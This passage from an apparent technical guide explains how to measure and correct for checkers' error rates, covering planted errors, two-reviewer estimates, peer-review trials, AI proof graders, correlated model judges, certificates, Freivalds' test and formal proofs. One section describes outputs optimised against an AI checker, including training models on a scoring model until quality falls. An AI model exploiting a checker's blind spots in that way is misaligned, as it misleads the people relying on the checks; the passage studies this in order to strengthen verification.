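Both corrections need a value for s, but errors are usually rare, so a random sample of ordinary work contains too few to estimate it well. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), 1,000 items include 20 defects, so a sample of 100 with the same mix has only two. Missing one of them changes the measured sensitivity by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead proposes a test set of 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items, with the results reweighted to match the real mix. Missing one of the 40 defects changes the measured sensitivity by 2.5 points.

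If there aren't enough known defects, someone can plant errors in a copy of the output, keep a list of them, and give the copy to a checker who doesn't know where they are. If the checker finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, but with so few errors, the true figure could be as low as 39% at 95% confidence. For 299 clean units, using 39% instead of 60% raises the bound to about 2.5%. Because this combines two 95% bounds, the overall confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

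Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the same checker finds nine real errors. If the checker finds real errors at the same 60% rate, there are about 15 in total, and about six have not been found.

The assumption that checkers find real errors as easily as planted ones is often too generous. A planted sign change tends to clash with the next line, while an author who has misunderstood a definition usually applies the misunderstanding consistently, so nothing looks out of place. If the checker finds 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the nine errors found imply a total of 30, with 21 unseen.

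Real errors from earlier work are better to plant, especially errors the same model made on the same kind of task. Errors that authors corrected after publication, like those in the papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected, had already got past the author and usually the referees. They are probably harder to find than average, so a test based on them may understate a checker's sensitivity. Testing the checker on both kinds gives a plausible range for its sensitivity.

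### Comparing two independent reviewers

Two reviewers can also estimate how many errors they both missed, without planting any, by checking the same units separately and comparing the errors they found. The mathematician George Pólya described the method for proofreaders in 1976, and ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a sensitivity of 50%. If the second reviewer's ten errors are half of all the errors, there are about 20:

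**estimated total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both**

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors out of an estimated 20, so about four remain unseen. The first reviewer caught six of the ten errors that the second reviewer found, so the first reviewer's sensitivity is 60%.

The estimate is rough when few errors are on both lists. In this example, its standard error is about three errors. If only two errors had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been 60, and if none had, the formula would have given no estimate.

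A more serious problem is that the formula treats the two reviewers' misses as independent. Suppose the output has another ten errors that neither reviewer can recognise, perhaps because both learned the same mistaken convention. Their lists and the estimate of 20 would not change, but 14 errors would remain instead of four.

The estimate can be far too low even if every error can be found. For example, an output might contain 20 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 80%, and 20 hard ones, of which each finds 20%. Each reviewer finds 20 errors, and about 14 are on both lists. The formula estimates a total of about 29, which leaves about three unseen. In fact, about 14 are unseen, nearly all of them hard.

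Reviewers who discuss the work before comparing lists, and AI checkers that tend to make the same mistakes, also increase the overlap and lower the estimate. The estimate is too high if the reviewers divide the work, for example if one checks mainly figures and the other mainly citations. In most other cases, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate is more informative if the reviewers have different training or use different methods.

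### How much human reviewers miss

Medical journals have run the largest experiments with planted errors. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues published one from the *BMJ*. They inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The median reviewer reported two errors, nobody reported more than five, and 16% reported none.

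Those figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has decided to reject a paper has little reason to keep listing its faults. Times Higher Education printed a letter from one of the reviewers, who had told the journal that the paper had "a number of fatal flaws", listed three, and offered to go through it more fully if asked.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed the results of 607 reviewers, some of them trained, in a later and larger trial at the same journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the trial used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers read each one. On average, they found 2.6 to about three of the major errors in a paper, or roughly 30%. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on one paper.

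Many reviewers still reached the right verdict. On the paper they read after the training stage, the untrained group found an average of 2.1 major errors, yet 76% of the group recommended rejection. When a paper has many serious faults, finding one or two is enough to justify rejecting it. The low detection rate matters much more for a paper with only one serious fault. A reviewer who finds 30% of major errors would miss that fault 70% of the time, and three such reviewers would all miss it 34% of the time if their misses were independent.

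Reviewers may miss a larger share of real errors than of errors planted to test them. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. That is lower than either *BMJ* result, which is consistent with planted errors being easier to find. But the comparison is loose, because a missing detail in a report is a different kind of fault from a flawed method.

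There is only weak evidence that training reviewers or choosing more experienced ones reduces the number of errors they miss. In the larger *BMJ* trial, trained reviewers found about three major errors in the paper they reviewed after training, compared with 2.1 for the untrained group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no overall effect of training on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot between trials.

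Callaham and Tercier's *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (2007) studied 306 reviewers whose 2,856 reviews editors had scored. According to the summary in *Peer Review*, no type of formal training or experience identified the good reviewers. Editors' scores don't directly measure sensitivity, but the finding is a reason to test checkers on known errors instead of relying on their credentials.

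These percentages should not be used directly in the formulas. Journal reviewers read a whole paper and write an opinion, and those in the larger *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours doing so. Someone who checks 60 claims one at a time against their sources may catch far more errors. Still, the trials show that the 100% sensitivity assumed by an uncorrected bound is very optimistic for an ordinary expert reading.

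### Speed, fatigue and over-reliance

A checker's sensitivity also depends on how fast they work. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had recorded how fast they reviewed their own work. Faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after allowing for differences in the developers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews caught just over half of the defects. A 5,000-line change takes at least 25 hours to review at that speed, so a team that allows five hours should assume a lower sensitivity.

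The evidence on fatigue is less clear. In English breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, usually in batches. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested whether the second reader should go through the batch in a different order, so that the two readers would be most tired on different cases. Across nearly 1.2 million women, the cancer detection rate was 0.88% with different orders and 0.87% with the same order, not a significant difference. The median batch had only 35 cases, so the trial is weak evidence about how well someone checks a proof in the sixth hour of reading. A team can measure the effect of fatigue on its own checkers by planting errors both early and late in a long session.

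Over-reliance on AI has a much larger measured effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
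| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Someone who reads an AI's confident summary before checking the output is in a similar position. Checkers can protect themselves by writing down their own verdict on each unit before looking at the AI's. If they normally see the AI's verdict first, the planted errors used to measure their sensitivity should also come with reassuring AI verdicts.

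### When the answer key is wrong

Even a grader who compares outputs with reference answers without making mistakes will reject correct work when the reference is wrong. As models improve, these cases make up a larger share of rejections. Suppose 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model's wrong answers never match them. If the model is wrong 40% of the time, about 13% of the answers marked wrong are right, and that share rises to about 83% if the model is wrong only 2% of the time.

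Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TheoPhysEval*, which used 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and answers, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The grading used numerical answers that are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra scored in the high eighties on the first grading, according to the physicist Suvrat Raju, one of the project's coordinators, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*.

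*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the team gave the model the human solutions and asked it to find its own mistakes. Its output attributed the mistakes to the human solutions and identified them. The specialists rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors, and in each of these cases the model's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. No model solved the one problem it missed, which Chandra and colleagues acknowledge involved some play on the terms in the question.

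Tabarrok concludes that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. The model did find the errors, but specialists settled each dispute by reworking the calculations. This is a sensible procedure for any disagreement with an answer key. Ideally, the person who reworks the problem shouldn't see either answer until the end, since a fluent argument for one could lead them to over-rely on it.

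A question can also be at fault. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two prompts that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they changed the key to accept each convention that had appeared in the answers. Such problems are common in older benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases were faults in the question, the key or the grading software. In one case, the software gave no credit for P ÷ (3√6) because the same quantity was written as √6P ÷ 18 in the key.

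On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61% to 87% after the physicists repaired 29 problems and dropped one. The grading method stayed the same, so the repairs to the questions and answers account for the rise. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose from 47% to 79% after corrections, but the second figure covers only 116 of the original 202 questions, so part of the rise may come from the different mix of questions.

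On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. This finds false rejections efficiently, but it can't find wrong answers that the grader accepted. Suppose a grader passes 80 of 100 answers, and reviewers find that 15 of the other 20 were right. The score would then seem to be 95%, but if four of the 80 passes were wrong, the true score is 91%.

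False passes are unlikely in TheoPhysEval, because a wrong calculation would have to produce the same hard-to-guess number as the answer key. They are much more likely with multiple-choice questions, or when a grader judges whether a long argument is convincing. In those cases, the reviewer should also recheck a random sample of the answers that passed.

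## Using AI systems as checkers

AI checkers miss errors and raise false alarms, as human reviewers do, so the same corrections for sensitivity and false alarms apply to them. The main difference is that AI checkers are cheaper. A team that can pay an expert to read five proofs may be able to have a model read all 500 several times each. How useful the model's verdicts are depends on the set-up and on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the model that produced the work.

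### Ways to set up an AI checker

In the simplest set-up, one model grades the output against a rubric, sometimes with a reference solution. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 48 olympiad solutions in which people had planted errors. No model agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

The grading scale can cause errors. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed only if all three AI judges passed it. Out of 1,000 proofs, this rule failed 76 that people had passed and passed 45 that people had failed. Of those 45, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5, which the judges could not give because their scale allowed only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

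Asking the same model several times and averaging its answers reduces the random part of its errors. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), one model's grades for 90 proofs correlated with human grades at 0.56 after a single pass and at 0.73 when averaged over five passes. The correlation rose above 0.8 only with a second, different model.

When each pass gives a pass-or-fail verdict, someone has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept a proof only if all eight passes accept it. On 94 test proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs caught from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. The same rule can be too strict with another model. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied it to 16 passes by the weaker gpt-oss-120b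 and found that it rejected more than 10% of valid competition solutions. Unanimous approval doesn't guarantee correctness either. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), human annotators found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that had passed all eight votes.

A checker can also go through an output step by step and report the first step that fails. Locating the error is harder than judging whether the output is correct. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly judged 88% of olympiad-style proofs as right or wrong, but gave a fully correct answer, including the first wrong step, for only 72%. Adding evidence from formal checks of individual steps raised these figures to 94% and 81%.

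False alarms accumulate when a checker examines a proof step by step. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, and its false alarms are independent, it will reject 87% of flawless 200-step proofs. Sun's checker limits this because it must name a specific flaw, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and re-examine that flaw before rejecting the proof.

An AI system can look for errors while a person decides whether the output is correct. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading the argument critically. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat agreement between models as independent confirmation.

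### One-sided verification and OSVerify

Accuracy is a poor target for a checker when valid solutions are rare. If one solution in 100 is valid, a checker that rejects everything is 99% accurate and useless. The objective in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, called *one-sided verification*, avoids this: reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping rejections of valid ones under a limit, such as 5%. Wrongly rejecting a valid solution may lose a discovery, while wrongly passing an invalid one costs an expert review. Nie and colleagues give a formula for that cost. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate:

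**expert reviews per valid solution found = 1 + (1 − p) × a ÷ (p × (1 − r))**

Suppose 5% of solutions are valid. Without a checker, experts review 20 solutions for each valid one. A checker that rejects 36% of invalid solutions and 5% of valid ones reduces this to about 14, and one that rejects 58% of invalid solutions reduces it to about nine.

OSVerify, the system that Nie and colleagues built for this purpose, separates finding possible errors from confirming them:

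1. A model splits the solution in two, and may split each half again.
2. For the whole solution and each piece, an *error proposer* lists possible errors. It always sees the full solution, so it doesn't lose context.
3. An *error validator* judges each proposed error 16 times as not real, minor or substantial.
4. The solution's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives.
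5. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold, which the user sets to keep false rejections within the limit.

The design relies on an error being easier to confirm than to find. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b, a weak model chosen to simulate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve reliably. "Voting" means judging the whole solution 16 times and rejecting it if enough verdicts are negative.

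| Test set | Invalid / valid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 58 / 50 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 / 37 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Research-level problems | 59 / 35 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested it on. In a more realistic test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify, without the trained validator, then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions (78%) and two of the 50 valid ones (4%). Voting with a threshold chosen the same way rejected none of the solutions. Because the test included only 50 valid solutions, the actual rate of false rejections could still be well above 5%.

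Plain voting stayed at about 40% on the Putnam set when the number of votes rose from 16 to 64. OSVerify uses a lot of computing, roughly 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, but it also did better than voting when both had the same token budget.

With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other AI reviews missed. It found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. It also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 50 years, after 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had found none. These cases come from OSVerify's developers, who don't report how many false alarms the experts had to read.

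### How accurate AI graders are

Kong and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on advanced proofs. Experts labelled 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and 11 models judged them.

| Checker | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 27% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% |

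None of these models is best on both measures, so the choice depends on which kind of mistake does more harm. The test is harder than ordinary checking because Kong and colleagues kept plausible proofs on which an AI checker had given inconsistent verdicts. Newer models probably do better.

An AI checker may correctly reject a proof but give the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis. A person who checks only the reported error may find that it isn't real and accept the invalid proof. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from treating harmless omissions or notation as serious errors.

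A code change is hard to judge from its text alone, because the text doesn't show what the author left out. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents' software changes that official tests had marked as right or wrong. In one set of 154 changes from GPT-5.4, 101 were defective, most often because something was missing. In a smaller design set, an 8-billion-parameter model given only the changed lines accepted all nine omissions.

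Guo and colleagues then added automatic checks, including AI-written tests that counted as evidence only if they failed on the original code. On 121 changes set aside for testing, this system caught 76% of the defective ones but also rejected 66% of the good ones. Rejecting 66% of all changes at random would have caught 66% of the defects, so the system was only slightly better than chance. Two of the six reviewer models judged all 122 test cases correctly when given the results of the official tests. The official tests also defined the right answers, so this result is an upper limit on what good tests could achieve.

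Running code can also reduce false rejections. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a filter for cases where an AI reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix. The filter runs both versions and reverses the rejection if both pass the tests and give the same outputs.

The evidence on research reports is weaker. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which AI judges of research scored below 55% accuracy and were worst at verifying evidence. Someone deciding whether to accept a report should not rely on an overall AI verdict, though the AI's specific objections may be worth following up.

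There is little direct evidence on how accuracy changes with length. In the OSVerify results, the system caught 58% of the invalid research-level solutions, compared with 70% of the invalid Putnam ones. The research-level solutions were much longer, but the problems were also harder, so length may not be the cause. The module-by-module method of Barkallah and colleagues checks proofs in blocks, so the amount of text per check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. But the number of checks does grow, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. A threshold set on ten-page proofs may therefore reject too many sound 100-page ones.

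### Combining an AI checker with a human sample

A common arrangement is a cascade, in which an AI checker screens every output and people check some of those it accepts. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, and the AI checker catches 80% of the flawed ones and passes 90% of the sound ones:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI checker accepts | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| AI checker rejects | 16 | 8 | 24 |

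Discarding the rejected outputs lowers the share of flawed ones from 20% to about 5% (4 of 76) without any human work. It also discards eight sound outputs, a third of the rejections. If each output took weeks to produce, it may be worth having a person check all 24 rejected outputs.

If people fully check a random 30 of the 76 accepted outputs and recognise every flaw, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the four flawed outputs, and on average they find 1.6. Removing those leaves about 3% of the accepted outputs flawed, a modest improvement for 30 expert reviews.

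The sample is more useful as a test of the AI checker. The 5% figure assumes that the checker catches 80% of flawed outputs, which may be wrong for this batch. If it catches only 40%, it accepts 12 flawed outputs, or 14% of all those it accepts. A sample of 30 would then contain about four flawed outputs on average, and almost certainly at least one. If all 30 are sound, people can be 95% confident that at most five of the 76 accepted outputs are flawed, regardless of what share of flawed outputs the checker catches.

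The table uses the error rates from the example and from Kong and colleagues' test to show how the result changes with the share of outputs that were flawed before checking.

| Checker | Accepted outputs that are flawed, if 20% were flawed at first | If 50% were flawed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14% | 39% |

*LemmaBench* (2026) shows that when few outputs are sound, an AI judge can accept a substantial share of flawed ones among those it passes. Models tried to prove 240 research-level lemmas, and an AI judge accepted between 7% and 12% of each model's proofs. Experts reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed 67% to 83%, depending on the model.

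### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

If two checkers each miss 20% of flawed outputs and their misses are independent, only 4% of flawed outputs get past both. But AI models tend to make mistakes on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this by having models choose the better of two responses and comparing their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

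If the two checkers' misses had that correlation, about 13% of flawed outputs would pass both. Adding the second checker to the cascade and accepting only outputs that pass both would then let through 2.6 flawed outputs, compared with 0.8 if the misses were independent.

The formula for effective sample size also works for a panel of judges, with ρ as the average correlation between their errors. It makes the three models above equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgements from five smaller models, each asked in two ways, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar loss on a different task, where nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the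 whole test would have been less than one.

Using models from different companies didn't help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of general language models and specialised grading models were also correlated, so passing cases from one to the other gained little.

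The correlation between leading models and much smaller ones was only 0.07, but the smaller ones were less accurate. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel of 11 models had the most independent information, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

The same problem affects a model that reviews its own work or the work of a closely related model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or model family. They also underrated stronger models, because they sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. This is another reason to measure a checker's error rates separately for each model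 whose work it checks.

An AI system that is good at avoiding an error may still miss it in someone else's work. In Kong and colleagues' tests, structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, accounted for only 2% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs but 22% of the flawed proofs it accepted as a checker.

### When outputs are optimised against the checker

An AI checker's measured accuracy applies to outputs like those it was tested on. Its accuracy can fall if people use its verdicts to select or revise outputs, or to train the model that produces them.

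Selection alone can make a checker's approval unreliable. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 100 and keeps trying until the checker from the cascade example accepts. That checker passes 20% of flawed attempts and 90% of sound ones, so it accepts an attempt after about five tries on average. The accepted attempt has a 96% chance of being flawed. The checker still judges each attempt as well as before, but the model has had repeated chances to produce an error that the checker misses.

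Revision has a similar effect, because authors fix the errors that the checker finds and leave those it misses. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. OSVerify found a major error in the first version, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. This is only one case, but it shows why a clean report from the systems that helped revise a proof is weak evidence that the proof is correct.

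AI checkers come under the most pressure when models are trained to score well with them. In a 2022 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI optimised language models against a learned scoring model. The scores kept rising, but quality rose at first and then fell, as judged by a larger model standing in for people. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) warns that AI judges of proof quality may also become less reliable as future models develop new writing styles, but it doesn't measure this.

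The usual protection is to hold back one checker until the output is final, and to have people check a random sample of what that checker accepts. Idrissi argues that these audits should continue even after a system has proved reliable, because it may behave differently after an update or on a new subject.

### Searching 793 papers for counterexamples

AI checkers are now cheap enough to run on a large part of a research literature. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes an October 2026 study by MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from 793 arXiv preprints and searched for explicit counterexamples to them. MathArena then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

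| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

These figures are the shares of papers in which the model found a counterexample, not the shares with errors. The share of earlier papers with serious errors could be well above 6%, because a true theorem with a wrong proof has no counterexample, and the model may fail to find a counterexample to a false theorem. But in many of the 64% of earlier papers with some counterexample, a reader would have understood what the author meant.

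The fall in major errors is also based on small numbers. The later figure is two papers out of 137, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%.

Gehrunger thinks the measured error rate most likely fell because some authors now run an AI check and fix what it finds before posting. That would be a real improvement, but it would be largest for the kinds of error that AI checkers can find. Gehrunger also suggests that models may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments, and over a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI. If the search were only a quarter as sensitive on the newer papers, the measured rate would have fallen by the same amount even if the true rate had not changed. Planting known errors in papers from both periods would show how much the sensitivity had changed.

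## Asking for output in a form that is cheap to check

People who commission work can ask for it in a form that makes errors easier to catch, which moves some of the effort from the checker to the producer. This is often worthwhile with AI systems, because an extra hour of a model's time usually costs much less than an hour of an expert's.

### Certificates

A *certificate* is extra material supplied with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer with little work. Sometimes the answer is its own certificate. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors in September 2026 to factor RSA-896, a challenge number of 270 digits. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the factors, without knowing how the search worked.

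Anyone can check a proposed solution to a set of equations by substituting the values. If the claim is that no solution exists, there are no values to substitute, but for linear equations a certificate can prove the claim. For example, the certificate for x + y = 3 and 2x + 2y = 7 is the pair of multipliers −2 and 1. Multiplying the first equation by −2 and the second by 1, then adding them, gives 0 = 1, which is impossible.

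Multipliers can also show that an answer is the best possible. Suppose an AI system reports that x + y can be at most 3 if x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 7. The values x = 2 and y = 1 show that 3 is achievable. Multiplying the first constraint by 2/5 and the second by 1/5, then adding the results, gives x + y ≤ 3, so nothing higher is possible. Planning problems with thousands of variables can be checked the same way, and the software that solves them usually produces the multipliers as a by-product.

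A certificate covers only the mathematical claim. If the constraints describe a factory, someone still has to check that they describe it correctly.

### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Some answers are quick to test even without a certificate. Multiplying two square grids of numbers (matrices) with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications by the standard method. In 1977, according to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016), Freivalds published a randomised test that checks a claimed product in a number of steps proportional to n². To test whether A × B = C:

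1. Choose a column r of n random entries, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ. Otherwise, repeat with a new r.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed product C has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

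| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

Half the choices expose the error. For any wrong product, at least half do. To see why, pick one wrong entry in C and fix every entry of r except the one that multiplies it. Switching that last entry from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both times. With independent choices of r:

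**chance that a wrong product passes k repetitions ≤ (1/2)<sup>k</sup>**

Ten repetitions reduce the chance of missing an error to about one in 1,000, and 20 reduce it to less than one in a million. A correct product always passes. Drawing the entries of r from a larger set makes each repetition less likely to miss an error. *Maverick* (2026), on verifying the work of AI services, uses arithmetic in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements. One repetition then misses an error with probability at most 1 divided by the number of elements.

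Each repetition takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, 20 repetitions take about 6 billion, compared with a trillion for recomputing the product by the standard method. Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap. For the 2×2 example, the test saves no work, because one repetition takes 12 multiplications and recomputing takes eight. *Maverick* notes that the test also saves no work when multiplying a matrix by a single column. If the software rounds its results, the checker has to allow a small difference, and errors smaller than the allowed difference can pass.

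Freivalds' test is far more likely than spot-checking to catch a single wrong entry in a large matrix product, because each repetition checks a random combination of the entries in every row. The product of two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices has 100 million entries, so if one is wrong, recomputing 20 at random has only a one in five million chance of finding it.

### Formal proofs

For a mathematical argument, the producer can write a formal proof, which a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq accepts only if every step follows. A textbook might state that the sum of two even numbers is clearly even, but a formal proof has to write the numbers as 2m and 2n, use the distributive law to turn 2m + 2n into 2(m + n), and match this to the definition of "even". Automatic tools fill in many such steps. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the completed proof against a fixed set of rules and rejects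 any faulty step, including one produced by a tool or an AI model.

The length of the proof then stops mattering to the human reader. Once the kernel has accepted the proof, the person only has to read the statement and its definitions, which may take an hour whether the proof has 1,000 steps or a million. A few things still rest on trust:

| Trusted part | What could be wrong | How to check it |
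|---|---|---|
| Statement | It is weaker than intended, or assumes something impossible | Read it closely and try it on simple cases |
| Definitions | A familiar term has an unusual meaning | Trace each term to a standard library, or test it on known examples |
| Axioms | The proof assumes the hard part, or leaves a gap marked for later | Have the proof checker list everything the proof assumes |
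| Proof checker | The kernel has a bug, or someone has altered the program | Rerun the proof on a clean copy, or on an independently written checker |

An impossible assumption is easy to overlook. If a theorem covers only numbers that are both above 3 and below 2, the kernel will accept any conclusion about them, because there are no such numbers.

The statement being proved deserves most of the reader's time. *Automation and Validation* argues that people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to have a proof checker accept a false result, since that requires an error in the proof that happens to exploit an unknown bug in the checker. It gives the example of collision-avoidance software whose correctness proof assumed that aircraft fly at exactly constant velocity.

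Formal proofs are tedious and slow for people to write, so few authors used to supply them. An AI system that writes the formal proof along with the result removes much of that obstacle, but the reader may still not understand the argument. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is by a researcher whose earlier paper was the starting point for an OpenAI proof. The researcher presumes that the proof is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it.

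### The PCP theorem

A proof checker normally reads every step, but the *PCP theorem* (short for probabilistically checkable proofs) shows that reading a few randomly chosen places can be enough if the producer first re-encodes the proof. Arora and Safra (1998), in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, proved that the number of bits a checker has to read can grow more slowly than the logarithm of the input's length. Arora, Lund and three colleagues soon reduced that number to a constant.

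The claim to be checked is that a formal statement has a proof of at most a certain length. The theorem guarantees two things:

- If the claim is true, there is an encoded proof that always passes the test.
- If the claim is false, whatever the producer submits passes with probability at most 1/2.

Repeating the test reduces the chance of accepting an incorrect proof as quickly as in Freivalds' test. Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition* gives the example of a proof of several thousand pages that would take mathematicians years to verify. Once a computer has re-encoded it, reading 300 bits is enough to reduce that chance to 2<sup>−100</sup>.

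This seems impossible, because a single bad line can ruin a proof. A simple encoding shows how one error can spread. It takes a three-bit message and records, for every group of positions, whether the bits there add up to an even number (0) or an odd one (1). The table compares two messages that differ only in the third bit.

| Positions added | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
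| Message 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Message 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

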